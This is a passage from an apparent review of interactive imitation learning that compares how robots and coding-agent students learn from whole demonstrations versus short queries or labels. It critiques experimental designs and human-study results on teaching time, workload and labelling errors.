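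WSRL started with a policy that already succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, while SERL started from scratch. The difference between their results therefore reflects pre-training at least as much as discarding data.

It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to expert demonstrations. The robot's old data came from an earlier reinforcement learning run and included many poor attempts, because Zhou and colleagues wanted to test learning from imperfect data. Poor attempts help a network learn values because they include the results of bad actions. In the simulated tasks, starting from the old value estimates helped most where the data covered a wide range of situations, and added no benefit in some others. Sixty good episodes cover a much narrower range, but they take up so little storage and computing time that there is hardly any practical reason to delete them, even if the learner should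 rely on them less as it improves.

### A pool of recordings in place of an expert

Stored demonstrations can also replace the expert in an experiment. *Robot Policy Transfer with Online Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) used them this way to study how a robot can adapt a policy from one task to another. A simulated arm had already learned to push a cube or to pick it up and place it. In each of eight scenarios, the learned policy then had to adapt to a change, such as a new object shape, half the friction, an obstacle or a different robot arm.

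The learner kept its old policy but started with a random value network. This makes sense because values learned under one reward and one level of friction may be wrong under another, even if many of the movements still work.

The learner chose its requests as EARLY does, but with a stricter threshold, requiring a rollout's score to be among the top two of 21. It trained with AWAC, an algorithm that makes the actions in its buffers more likely, weighting each by exp(A/λ), where A is the action's estimated advantage over the policy's average and λ is a setting. With λ = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of an average one. The policy update uses only actions that somebody has tried, which reduces the risk from wrong estimates for untried actions.

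For each scenario, one person had used a joystick to record 30 successful episodes in advance, from random starts. When the learner requested an episode, the program returned the recording with the nearest start instead of querying a live expert. In the pushing task with an obstacle, the cube starts somewhere in an area of 30 by 4 centimetres. With 30 recorded starts spread uniformly at random, the nearest would be about 1 centimetre from the requested start on average, so the learner received episodes close to what it had requested. A recording picked at random would start about 10 centimetres away on average.

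The paper is inconsistent about how many demonstrations the learner could request. One sentence gives the number as 10 and then, in brackets, as N_d = 20. Ten is more likely, because the paper also gives 10 for the comparison methods. The 20 may be a slip, since it is also the length of the score history. If the learner did receive 20, the comparison was unfair, because the learner had twice as many demonstrations as the other methods.

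Averaged over ten training runs, the new method succeeded around 100% of the time in six scenarios, about 80% in another and over 70% in the last. The other methods mostly stayed below 20%, although AWAC given 10 randomly chosen recordings from the start reached 100% in one scenario and about 60% in another. On three tasks with a real robot arm, the new method succeeded in 10, 8 and 5 out of ten trials, and AWAC in 0, 0 and 5.

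This comparison with AWAC comes closest to testing the effect of the requests, since both methods start from the same policy and use the same pool. But Hou and colleagues' learner also sampled equally from two buffers and used layer normalisation, which makes training more stable, while they describe the AWAC baseline as using its original settings. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how the learner used its demonstrations, not from which ones it requested or when.

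A pool of stored demonstrations works well for testing whether demonstrations from some starting points are more useful than those from others. Every method draws on the same person's recordings, so differences in the demonstrator's skill can't explain the results, and researchers can repeat the training many times without tiring anybody. Hou and colleagues call the set-up "equivalent to having a real human expert available throughout the training phase", but that holds only if the expert would always respond in the same way. The pool also leaves out the expert's waiting, lapses in concentration and switching between situations, and it contains no failed attempts. If the learner asks twice for a demonstration from the same starting point, a person could show a different route the second time. The pool may return the same recording, since the paper doesn't mention removing recordings after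 use.

The pool also can't show that asking saves human work, because the demonstrator recorded all 240 episodes, 30 for each scenario, before the learner requested any. Anyone with those recordings could give the learner all 30 at once, and the study doesn't test whether choosing 10 would be better.

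## Experiments with simulated demonstrators

A simulated demonstrator, such as a planning program or a trained policy, can answer thousands of queries at almost no cost, so researchers can give every method the same number of labels and repeat each training run many times. They can then compare how much the learner improves per label or per episode when it requests whole demonstrations and when it requests single actions. They can also ask questions that a person would struggle to answer, such as how much force each joint of a robot should apply halfway through a fall.

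A simulated demonstrator answers immediately and never gets tired or confused, so a simulation can show how useful correct answers are, but not how long people would take to give them or how many they would get wrong. Adding random errors to the labels only partly fixes this, because a person who reacts late probably does so at every sharp turn, and errors that follow a pattern don't average out.

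### Active DQN: short requests in four control tasks

Chen and colleagues tested Active DQN on balancing a pole on a cart (Cart-Pole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), getting an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). They ran each method 20 times per task and counted the training steps each needed to reach a target score. To make the demonstrators realistic, they used partly trained networks that scored below the target on average. In Lunar Lander, for example, the demonstrator averaged 155 points and the target was 200.

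Each method with a demonstrator received the same number of demonstrated steps: 200 in Cart-Pole, 100 in Acrobot, 500 in Mountain Car and 3,000 in Lunar Lander. One method, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), received them in advance and trained on them before acting for the first time. Three others received five steps per query during training. They asked in every state until the budget ran out, at random moments, or when Active DQN's uncertainty rule told them to. A mixed method received half the steps in advance and half through the rule. The table gives the median number of training steps, in thousands:

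| Task | No demonstrations | In advance (DQfD) | Half in advance | Every state at first | Random moments | Active DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bootstrapped network (ten heads)* | | | | | | |
| Cart-Pole | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Acrobot | 57 | 38 | 49 | 45 | 31 | 25 |
| Mountain Car | 210 | 140 | 135 | 170 | 100 | 85 |
| Lunar Lander | 260 | 500 | 267.5 | 310 | 217.5 | 205 |
| *Noisy network* | | | | | | |
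| Cart-Pole | 13 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Acrobot | 114 | 95 | 75 | 73 | 55 | 8 |
| Mountain Car | 190 | 300 | 255 | 295 | 170 | 230 |
| Lunar Lander | 355 | 402.5 | 212.5 | 500 | 160 | 47.5 |

In Lunar Lander with the bootstrapped network, Active DQN needed 205,000 steps to solve the task, compared with 500,000 for DQfD. Training stopped at 500,000 steps, so more than half of the DQfD runs probably never solved it, and the real gap may be larger.

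Active DQN was not the fastest method in three of the eight rows. In Mountain Car with the noisy network, it was slower than both asking at random and learning without a demonstrator. In Cart-Pole, the mixed method was faster with both networks, and DQfD was faster with the noisy one. But those two methods had 10,000 steps of pre-training on the demonstrations. The table evidently leaves these steps out, since both methods' totals for Cart-Pole are below 10,000.

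In Lunar Lander with the bootstrapped network, asking at random moments took 217,500 steps. This was only 12,500 more than Active DQN, while DQfD took 295,000 more than Active DQN. Choosing the right moments therefore mattered much less here than receiving the demonstrations in short pieces during training, without pre-training. The uncertainty rule made a bigger difference with the noisy network, where it reduced the median from 160,000 steps to 47,500 in Lunar Lander and from 55,000 to 8,000 in Acrobot.

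Comparing the learner that asked in every state with the one that asked at random indirectly tests the effect of demonstration length. The first learner kept asking until its budget ran out, so the expert in effect performed whole episodes at the start of training. Spreading the same number of steps over random moments led to faster learning in seven of the eight rows and made no difference in the other. The random requests also came later in training, so the faster learning may partly reflect their timing.

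The budgets covered very few whole episodes. An average expert episode in Lunar Lander lasts about 785 steps, so 3,000 steps amount to fewer than four episodes. The budget covered about 3.7 episodes in Mountain Car, 1.2 in Cart-Pole and only 0.8 in Acrobot. So few episodes give a learner very little variety, whereas 3,000 steps split into pieces of five can come from 600 different moments.

The result also depends on the expert's quality. Chen and colleagues suggest that DQfD does badly early on because it first copies an imperfect demonstrator and then has to correct what it learned. When they repeated the Lunar Lander experiment with a perfect expert, both DQfD and Active DQN solved it quickly. When that expert acted at random 40% of the time, both learned more slowly and ended with worse scores. With a consistent but mediocre expert, Active DQN scored almost as well as with the perfect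 one, while DQfD still did poorly.

### EARLY: whole episodes in three navigation tasks

Hou and colleagues found an advantage for whole episodes in their vehicle tasks. In the easiest task, the vehicle starts somewhere on a line and drives to a fixed goal. In the next, the goal also varies along a line. In the hardest, the start and the goal can each be anywhere in an area. The demonstrator, a route-planning program called RRT*, provided 60 episodes, except to the method that asked for isolated actions, which received the same total number of steps. Each learner could train for 100,000 environment steps.

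EARLY reached the demonstrator's level in all three tasks. In the easiest, it took about 40,000 steps, compared with 80,000 for I-ARLD, which requests a few actions at a time, and 97,000 for DDPG-LfD, which receives its episodes before training. In the two harder tasks, I-ARLD and DDPG-LfD stayed well below the demonstrator's level. Behaviour cloning and GAIL, another imitation method, didn't solve any of the tasks.

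These methods differ in several ways at once. The last row of the table describes a learner that Hou and colleagues didn't test:

| Method | Length of request | Where the demonstration starts | Timing | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY | Whole episode | The start with the highest score | During training | Soft actor-critic |
| I-ARLD | A few actions | An uncertain state in a rollout | During training | Soft actor-critic |
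| DDPG-LfD | Whole episode | A random start | Before training | DDPG |
| Missing control | Whole episode | A random start | During training | Soft actor-critic |

EARLY and I-ARLD, whose method comes from *Active Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Chen, Chen and Lin, 2023), both build on soft actor-critic. But I-ARLD requests help wherever the learner is uncertain, including places it reached by mistake, while EARLY always requests a route from a normal starting position. The 40,000-step difference could come from the length of the demonstrations or from where they begin.

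DDPG-LfD resembles EARLY only in the length of its demonstrations. It uses DDPG, an older algorithm for continuous actions, so some of the 57,000-step difference between the two methods may be unrelated to demonstrations. Hou and colleagues also tuned EARLY's query ratio separately for each task, but ran DDPG-LfD and I-ARLD with the default settings from the original papers.

Behaviour cloning's complete failure is surprising, because 60 good routes should be enough to learn something about driving to a fixed goal. It may have failed because RRT* builds its routes from randomly chosen points, so the routes may pass an obstacle on the left in one episode and on the right in the next. A learner that averages the two would drive straight into the obstacle. EARLY would be less vulnerable because it also learns from the reward.

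The missing control would isolate the value of choosing the start if it stored its demonstrations as EARLY does and requested them at the same times. Another control could test whether the timing matters by asking at fixed intervals for an episode from the highest-scoring start. Such controls are necessary because, in the Active DQN results, random requests were almost as good as chosen ones in some tasks and far worse in others.

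The group's follow-up, *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, replaces the score with a fixed order of difficulty. The learner first receives one complete demonstration. It then requests episodes that start about as far from the goal as a point near the end of that demonstration, and gradually moves the starting points further back. In a cube-picking task, for instance, the requested positions lie on an arc around the goal that gets wider during training.

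In four simulated robot-arm tasks with obstacles, this method reached higher final success rates than three other methods and needed less experience. But the learner also practises from these easier starts, favouring those from which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Such practice can speed up learning when reward is rare, even without new demonstrations, so the requests may explain only part of the improvement.

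### STAGGER: one label from each rollout

Li and Zhang compared single labels with recorded episodes by cost. The learner controlled a simulated body in four tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D), with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The demonstrator was a trained neural network, and the learner used the same kind of network, so in principle the learner could copy the demonstrator almost exactly. They ran each method ten times.

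At C = 1, where a requested label costs the same as a recorded pair, STAGGER learned more per label than behaviour cloning and gave more stable results. On several tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. Its advantage was smaller on the easier Ant and Hopper tasks. Li and Zhang suggest that single labels could still be worthwhile on Walker2D at C = 3.

The amount of recorded data was again small. The main comparison with WARM-STAGGER covers up to 400 labels for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for the other two tasks. Cloning received its pairs in order along recorded episodes, so 400 pairs covered less than half of a full-length episode, while STAGGER's 400 labels came from 400 separate rollouts. Part of STAGGER's advantage could therefore come from greater variety rather than from labelling states that the learner had reached. Li and Zhang could test this by cloning from one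 randomly chosen state in each of 400 expert episodes, which would take little effort with a simulated demonstrator. The pattern was similar in longer tests with up to 2,000 or 4,000 labels, but those still amount to only two or four full-length episodes.

WARM-STAGGER took an eighth, a quarter or half of its labels from recorded data before it requested labels for single states. At C = 1, it performed about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. At C = 2, it was the best choice overall when it had a suitable amount of recorded data. At C = 2 and a total cost of 400, for example, a learner that starts with 100 recorded pairs can request 150 labels. The suitable amount varied between tasks, and the experiments don't provide a rule for finding it in advance.

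Li and Zhang also simulated a version of their cliff-edge task with 200 states on the edge and 1,000 on the slope. Behaviour cloning improved slowly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slope, because none showed how to leave the rest area. With 200 recorded pairs, WARM-STAGGER still had to explore the edge first. With 800 pairs, it learned much faster than behaviour cloning or STAGGER.

Another of their experiments changed only the number of labels per rollout. TRAGGER, their version of DAgger that labels whole rollouts, did much worse than STAGGER on Ant and HalfCheetah for the same number of labels, and often worse than cloning. In those two tasks, the simulated body moves badly early in training but the episode almost always continues to the end, so the demonstrator labels up to 1,000 similar states. The difference was smaller in Hopper and Walker2D, where an episode ends when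 the body falls. In the cliff-edge task, the two methods did almost equally well.

Li and Zhang suggest a compromise, such as labelling 50 states from each rollout, and mention an earlier study in which this gave comparable results.

### Grid worlds: the effect of a more capable learner

Laskey and colleagues varied the complexity of the policies the learner could represent. They generated 100 grids of 15 by 15 squares, in which a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding penalty squares. The robot had a 16% chance of moving somewhere other than intended. The demonstrator was a program that had calculated the best action for every square. One learner received demonstrated episodes, and the other received a single episode followed by DAgger's labels on its own rollouts.

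With a simple linear model, DAgger did better, although neither learner reached the demonstrator's score. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, which could represent the demonstrator's policy, both learners reached the demonstrator's score at the same rate. DAgger's advantage therefore came from the linear model's limits. A learner that can't avoid some errors benefits from training on the situations where it will make them.

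The researchers then replaced the demonstrator's labels with random ones 30% of the time. Both learners needed more data but still reached the demonstrator's score at similar rates.

In another task, DAgger did worse than learning from whole demonstrations. The learner had to move a simulated object to a target, and the object's mass was four times as large in a region beyond the target. The demonstrator used one linear rule for the normal region and another for the heavy one, but the learner could represent only one rule. Demonstrated episodes stayed in the normal region, so one rule was enough and the learner matched the demonstrator. With DAgger, the learner overshot into the heavy region, collected labels there and had to fit a single rule to labels from both regions. Across 200 trials, its average performance never reached the demonstrator's.

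In the grid worlds, the limited learner kept visiting the states that DAgger labelled, so those states mattered for its final performance. In the moving-object task, as at the fork with the dirt road, the extra labels covered a region that a good policy would avoid.

### Coding agents that learn from larger models

For language models, the demonstrator in an experiment can be the same kind used in practice, because developers often train a small model to carry out tasks by having it imitate a larger one. A demonstration then takes computing time, and the demonstrator doesn't tire. Two recent studies compared complete runs by the larger model with help partway through the smaller model's runs. In both, the task was to fix a bug in a software project by reading files, editing code and running tests.

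Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let the small model start each run and handed control to the larger one after a random number of turns, up to 30. They kept only runs that passed the project's tests, and trained only on the turns taken by the larger model. The table gives the results for a student with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs:

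| Additional training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 complete runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 complete runs | 40.0% |

The larger student fixed 23 more bugs after training on the equal mixture than after training on 2,000 complete runs, a relative improvement of 13%. For a smaller student, the improvement was 14%. However, the larger student had already trained on 2,000 complete expert runs, so it may have had more left to learn from takeovers. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained it on its own turns before the takeover, it fixed 31.8% of the bugs, and almost all of the improvement disappeared.

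Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, had the larger model label every turn in runs that both models contributed to. In one version, the program picked at random which model acted at each turn. In the other, the small model started and the larger one finished. The larger model acted less often as training went on. The researchers tested the students on 466 of the same benchmark's bugs:

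| Size of student | Complete expert runs | Student starts, expert finishes | Random choice at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 22.9% | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 23.4% | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Each percentage has a sampling error of about two points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. But labelled mixed runs did better than complete expert runs in all four comparisons, even though a filter had removed failed attempts from the complete runs. With about 3,000 training samples, both versions also did better on a 100-bug subset than a method that used only the student's own runs. Li and colleagues explain that an untrained student often gets stuck early and produces runs it can learn little from.

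*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues against labelling every step, because it is often unclear until later whether an action was right, and because the larger model also makes mistakes. These are good reasons to check labels where possible, but the labels in the coding experiments were useful without checking.

### Why the results disagree

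The studies measure efficiency in different units. Chen and colleagues and Hou and colleagues fix the number of demonstrated steps and measure how long the learner trains. Li and Zhang count only labels, not training steps. With 400 labels, STAGGER may use up to 400,000 environment steps, four times as many as Hou and colleagues allowed each learner in total. A method that does very well in one study can therefore run out of environment steps in another.

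Budget size may also help explain why short requests did well in some studies and whole episodes did well in another. The studies of Active DQN and STAGGER used at most about four episodes' worth of demonstrated steps. With so little data, recording a whole episode uses many of the available labels on similar states, while short requests can cover more varied ones. EARLY had 60 episodes, enough to cover many different starting points.

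The tasks also differ in where the learner has trouble. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft always starts near the top of the screen and the difficult decisions come later, so choosing the starting point would help little. In the vehicle tasks, the start and the goal largely determine which obstacles are in the way. Hou and colleagues think I-ARLD learned more slowly because most of its requests taught it how to get out of dead ends instead of how to avoid them.

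The coding studies may not contradict Laskey and colleagues, even though language models can represent very complicated policies and still benefited from help on their own runs. A 4-billion-parameter model may be unable to copy a 30-billion-parameter one exactly, and neither study had unlimited demonstrations. Li and colleagues measured how far the 4-billion-parameter student's predictions differed from the larger model's in the student's own runs. With complete expert runs as training data, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixed runs, it stayed near 0.10. The student resembles the linear model in the grid worlds more than the decision trees, because further expert runs didn't bring it closer to the expert in the situations its own actions created.

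## Experiments in which people gave both kinds of teaching

Researchers can compare how well people give each kind of teaching by having the same people try both. Laskey and colleagues did this with a real robot, and their participants taught it better by demonstrating than by labelling.

### Driving a robot or labelling its attempts

Ten students at UC Berkeley taught a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster of four. They knew about robotics but not about the learning methods. At each step, the arm could turn by up to 1.5 degrees and extend or retract by up to 1 centimetre. The learner's state was an image from a camera above the table. An attempt succeeded if the centre of at least one object ended up 10 centimetres or more from the centres of all the others.

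Each student practised both kinds of teaching, then gave 20 demonstrations by driving the arm with a game controller. Next, they gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 of the learner's rollouts. The order of these two parts varied between students so that practice wouldn't favour either. The labelling followed DAgger, in two rounds of 20 rollouts. For each rollout, the student watched a video at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have turned and extended. The experiment took about two hours per person.

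For each student, Laskey and colleagues trained one policy on 60 driven demonstrations and another on 20 driven demonstrations and 40 labelled rollouts. They tested every policy on 30 new arrangements of the objects. The policies trained only on driven demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained on both kinds of data.

Laskey and colleagues suspected two causes. The learner's mistakes lead to states that need complicated recoveries, such as backing away from the objects, which may be harder to learn. People may also label badly. To examine the first cause, they measured how well the policies predicted the students' actions in trajectories held back from training. The average errors were 2.1 millimetres and 0.5 degrees for driving, and 3.4 millimetres and 0.8 degrees for labelling. The researchers describe both differences as statistically significant,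 but the differences are only about 1.3 and 1.6 times their combined standard errors, which is weak evidence. Inconsistent labels would also be hard to predict, so this measurement can't separate the two causes.

In a second test, five of the students drove the robot through five more demonstrations each, then used the labelling interface to reproduce their own actions. The correlation between the actions and the labels was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension. Squaring these values gives the variation they share, about 36% for rotation and 5% for extension. The states came from the students' own driving, so strange situations created by the learner can't explain the mismatch.

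The low figure for extension may exaggerate the problem. If the students mostly pushed the arm forward at a steady speed, there was little variation for the labels to match, and even small errors would reduce the correlation. The students also had to translate movements of a controller into movements of a mouse.

Labelling is hard even with a good interface, because the person never sees the effect of the action they suggest. Someone driving the arm doesn't need to know in advance exactly how far it will turn, because they can see when it turns too far and turn it back. The recording then includes the recovery. Someone labelling a video has to predict the effect. If they suggest too large a turn, the arm in the video still follows the learner's action, so they don't see the mistake and may repeat it in the next frame.

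Reaction time causes a similar problem. A driver who notices an obstacle late can turn harder to make up for it, but when a person labels a moving picture, a late reaction attaches the right action to the wrong state. At ten states per second, a delay of half a second puts every label five states too late.

### Correcting each person's labels

If somebody's labelling errors follow a pattern, a program may be able to learn the pattern and undo it. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, in *MIND MELD* (2022), tested this in a driving simulator with a real steering wheel. Their method works as follows:

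1. A person watches 16 prerecorded drives, some successful and some not, and turns the wheel to show how they would steer. The wheel has no effect on the car.
2. A planning program calculates the correct steering at every moment of these drives.
3. A neural network learns to predict the difference between the person's label and the correct one. It uses the person's labels from shortly before and after that moment, along with a few numbers that describe the person's style.
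4. For each new person, the network stays the same, and the method only adjusts the style numbers to fit that person's labels on the prerecorded drives.

The researchers trained the network on data from 76 people and tested it with 42 others. For those 42, the correction improved the labels on the prerecorded drives by 37.6%. The style numbers correlated with how much people over- or under-steered (−0.47) and with how early or late they reacted (0.49).

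The 42 people then taught a car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. Each taught it in three ways, in random order: by driving whole episodes for behaviour cloning, by labelling for ordinary DAgger, and by labelling with the correction. With corrected labels, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with uncorrected labels and 2.6 times as often as with whole episodes. The advantage over uncorrected labels tended to be larger for people who reacted late.

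This supports the idea that poor labels limit DAgger's performance, because the two labelling methods differed only in the correction. However, the experiment doesn't reproduce Laskey and colleagues' result, because even with uncorrected labels the car ended up closer to the ball on average than with whole episodes (24.8 compared with 28.2 in the simulator's units). One possible reason is that people drove and labelled with the same steering wheel, so they didn't have to translate their movements from one device to another.

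The correction takes work that the number of demonstrations doesn't include. Every new teacher has to label the prerecorded drives first, and the designers need similar tasks for which a program can already calculate the right answer. Schrum and colleagues assume that a person's style stays the same from one task to the next, but expect it may change over longer periods.

Participants did the same job in both labelling conditions, but they rated the workload 8.1 points lower on NASA-TLX when the program corrected their labels, presumably because the car was learning. A lower workload score can therefore reflect a more successful learner as well as an easier request. The difference between whole episodes and uncorrected labels was only 2 points and not statistically significant.

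### EARLY's study with 18 people

The students in Laskey and colleagues' study labelled every state in a rollout, which is more than a selective learner would request. Hou and colleagues compared whole episodes with short requests in a pilot study of EARLY. They recruited 18 people on a university campus, all with some experience of machine learning and seven with extensive experience. Participants used a joystick to steer the simulated vehicle in the easiest of the three navigation tasks.

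After up to five minutes of practice, each person taught with three methods, in an order that varied between participants:

- With self-chosen demonstrations, the person picked 60 starting positions that they thought would help the learner most and drove from each one to the goal. The learner, DDPG-LfD, began training only afterwards.
- With isolated queries, the I-ARLD method reset the vehicle to a few moments before the learner needed help, and the person demonstrated the next few steps. The total number of steps was the same as in 60 episodes.
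- With EARLY, the learner picked the starting positions during training, and the person drove 60 whole episodes.

The table gives the averages:

| | EARLY | Isolated queries | Self-chosen demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps until the learner converged | 54,000 | 69,000 | 93,000 |
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX) | 4.56 | 8.33 | 9.06 |
| Human time, in minutes | 3.22 | 11.48 | 7.07 |

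The paper's text gives no units for the first and last rows. Counting steps in thousands fits the training limit of 100,000. Minutes are the only plausible unit for the time, because a person can't drive 60 episodes in three seconds and the three sessions are unlikely to have taken 22 hours.

All the differences in learning speed and human time were statistically significant. Mental demand was significantly lower with EARLY than with either other method, and those two did not differ significantly from each other. Hou and colleagues tested each workload scale separately, which increases the risk of a chance difference on one of them. The mental demand result would still be significant after correction for six scales, because its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0007.

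None of the other workload scales showed a significant difference. On average, EARLY had the lowest demands on all of them except time pressure, which was lower for self-chosen demonstrations, as one would expect when people can work at their own pace. With only 18 participants, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

EARLY needed about 15,000 fewer environment steps than isolated queries when people gave the demonstrations, and 40,000 fewer when a planning program gave them. Letting participants choose where to start seems to have helped little, since DDPG-LfD needed 93,000 steps with their demonstrations and 97,000 with the planning program's demonstrations from random starts.

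### Planning where to start

EARLY and self-chosen demonstrations required the same amount of driving, 60 whole episodes, but each episode took about 3.2 seconds of human time with EARLY and 7.1 seconds when people chose the start. Most of the extra time probably went into deciding where to begin, even though the starts varied only along a line.

Participants disagreed about which starting positions would help. Nine tried to spread them evenly, two picked them at random, and three began with an even spread and later switched to random choices. The other four looked for "critical" positions with several equally good routes to the goal. Hou (2025), in *Active Robot Learning from Demonstrations for Sub-Optimal Human Teaching*, makes the general point that someone can be excellent at a task and still choose poor demonstrations for teaching it.

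The study made this choice unusually hard, because participants had to give all their demonstrations before the learner started training and so couldn't see where it failed. In *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration*, Zang, Tian and colleagues found that people gave better demonstrations when they could interact with the learner, partly because they adapted to its performance. A person who had just watched the vehicle crash three times from the left end of the line would have a good idea of where to start the next demonstration. Letting participants watch the learner would take more of their time, but it would test human choice more fairly.

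People rated whole episodes about as mentally demanding as isolated queries when they had to choose the starting positions themselves. EARLY's requests were easier, probably because it chose the starting positions for them. A program that picked starting positions at random would remove the same burden without measuring the learner's uncertainty, but Hou and colleagues didn't test one. The lower mental demand therefore supports telling people where to start, but not EARLY's particular way of choosing.

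As in the simulated comparison, the two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the 39,000-step gap in learning speed is not due only to the choice of starts.

### What each switch adds

In the isolated queries, the learner chose the situations, so people had no starts to plan. The additional time came from elsewhere. Before each request, the program replayed several moments of context, and the person had to recognise the situation and take control. A simple model describes the total human time:

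T = Q × (S + n × t)

Q is the number of queries, S is the switching time for each one, n is the number of steps the person demonstrates per query, and t is the time per step. Suppose a step takes 0.1 seconds. Ten episodes of 60 steps and 120 requests of five steps both contain 600 steps, or one minute of driving. The total depends on the switching time:

| Switching time per query | Ten 60-step episodes | 120 five-step requests | Ratio |
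|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 1.0 |
| 0.5 seconds | 65 seconds | 120 seconds | 1.8 |
| 2 seconds | 80 seconds | 300 seconds | 3.8 |
| 5 seconds | 110 seconds | 660 seconds | 6.0 |
| 20 seconds | 260 seconds | 2,460 seconds | 9.5 |

With a switching time of 5 seconds, the short requests take 120 × (5 + 0.5) = 660 seconds and the episodes take 10 × (5 + 6) = 110. The difference is always 110 times the switching time, because the short requests need 110 more switches. The ratio of the two times is 6 here and can't exceed 12, the ratio of the numbers of queries. The ratio of the times is also the cost ratio C for these requests, so at 5 seconds per switch, a step from a short request has to teach the learner six times as much as a step from an episode to be as useful per second of human time.

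The model can account for the times in Hou and colleagues' study even if each switch was quite short. They don't report the average length of an episode, but suppose it was 60 steps and each isolated query was for five. People then answered 720 isolated queries in 689 seconds and drove 60 of EARLY's episodes in 193 seconds. If the switching time was the same for both methods, these totals imply about 0.75 seconds per switch and 0.04 seconds per step. Switching 720 times instead of 60 would then be enough to more than triple the total time, even though each switch took less than a second.

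This comparison is less certain because Hou and colleagues describe isolated queries as requests for a few steps, but report that participants in the user study drove to the goal in both of the methods where the learner asks. If participants did that for isolated queries, the difference in time would need another explanation.

With their similar measure of burden, which counts switches in both directions, Hoque and colleagues calculate a *cutoff latency*, the switching time above which fewer, longer takeovers cost less. In one test, a person helped a robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. Over ten trials, their method LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions. If a switch takes as long as L actions, LazyDAgger requires less time when

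21L + 43 < 53L + 34

This is true when L is above 0.28, so the longer takeovers are less of a burden even if a switch takes only a third as long as an action. They also led to eight successful trials, compared with two for the shorter takeovers. In three simulated control tasks, the cutoffs for L were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 actions. Short takeovers can therefore be the better choice when switching is almost instant, for example when the person is already watching with a hand on the controls. When switches are slow, the time the person spends in control hardly matters, so *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) treats limiting the number of interventions as equivalent to limiting the human burden.

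The model leaves out the time people spend waiting between queries. With EARLY's settings for this task, the learner would make its 60 requests over roughly 200 of its own rollouts. If each rollout took ten seconds on a real robot, the demonstrator might have to stay nearby for more than half an hour to do about three minutes of driving. A demonstrator who chose the starts could finish all 60 demonstrations in one sitting and leave, so the method that took twice as long in the study might be more convenient in practice.

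### Interfaces that may decide the result

Switching can also reduce the quality of the answers. Packard and Ontañón (2018), in *A User Study on Learning from Human Demonstration*, therefore expected many short demonstrations to be harder for people than a single long one. They had 20 people teach a program to solve a puzzle in which the player fills in thermometers on a five-by-five board. Each person used both DAgger and the researchers' own method, SALT, which hands control to the person when five versions of the policy disagree about the next move and takes it back when they all agree.

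People rated the mental effort of teaching at 2.75 out of 5 with SALT and 4.65 with DAgger. They could stop whenever they liked, and taught for an average of 12.7 boards with SALT and 7.7 with DAgger. With DAgger, 14 of the 20 stopped because they felt the program wasn't learning, and another four because they were frustrated. With SALT, the most common reason was boredom, which seven people gave.

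The way Packard and Ontañón implemented DAgger probably contributed to these ratings. People had to enter a move for every state during play, but the program sometimes made its own move instead. Participants found it jarring to end up somewhere they didn't expect, and many said it felt as if the program wasn't listening. The researchers chose this version because they thought it unrealistic to ask people to label a long series of states afterwards. Two other teams also call their method DAgger, but they gave people quite different tasks. Laskey and colleagues' students labelled states afterwards, so nobody overruled them, but they had to work from a video with a mouse. Schrum and colleagues' participants turned a wheel while the car drove itself.

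The participants were also right that the puzzle program was learning badly with DAgger. Its score barely changed as it got more data. Packard and Ontañón had seen the same problem with simulated demonstrators, so human error can't be the main cause. As in the driving simulator, the learner's poor performance may have made the teaching feel harder.

The participants and tasks limit how far these results extend. Most participants were students, and everyone in Hou and colleagues' study already knew something about machine learning. People without that background might worry less about choosing starting positions, or find the choice even harder. In the joystick task, even the slowest method took less than 12 minutes, which is too short to show how tired people become over a day of teaching. The task was also easy to restart, whereas someone teaching a real robot may have to rearrange a table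 before every episode. That would increase the switching time for whole episodes, while a short request could begin wherever the robot had stopped.

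## How the form and timing of requests affect demonstrators

A robot that needs help can ask a person to perform the task, carry out a motion itself and ask whether it was right, or ask a general question about the task. People can answer the two kinds of question in seconds, but the quickest requests aren't always the easiest for them.

### Verdicts, demonstrations and general questions

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared three kinds of question. Each of 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink, guiding its arm through each motion twice. Simon then asked two questions about each skill:

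- For the cereal, it asked for a *verdict*. It performed a pouring motion and asked whether it could pour like that. Cakmak and Thomaz call this a label query, but the answer is a yes or no about a whole motion, unlike a state-action label.
- For the salt, it asked for a demonstration. It moved its arm to a new position and asked the person to show it how to add salt from there.
- For the drink, it asked about a *feature*, a general property of the skill, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

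The table gives the average times in seconds:

| Request | Robot asks | Person answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
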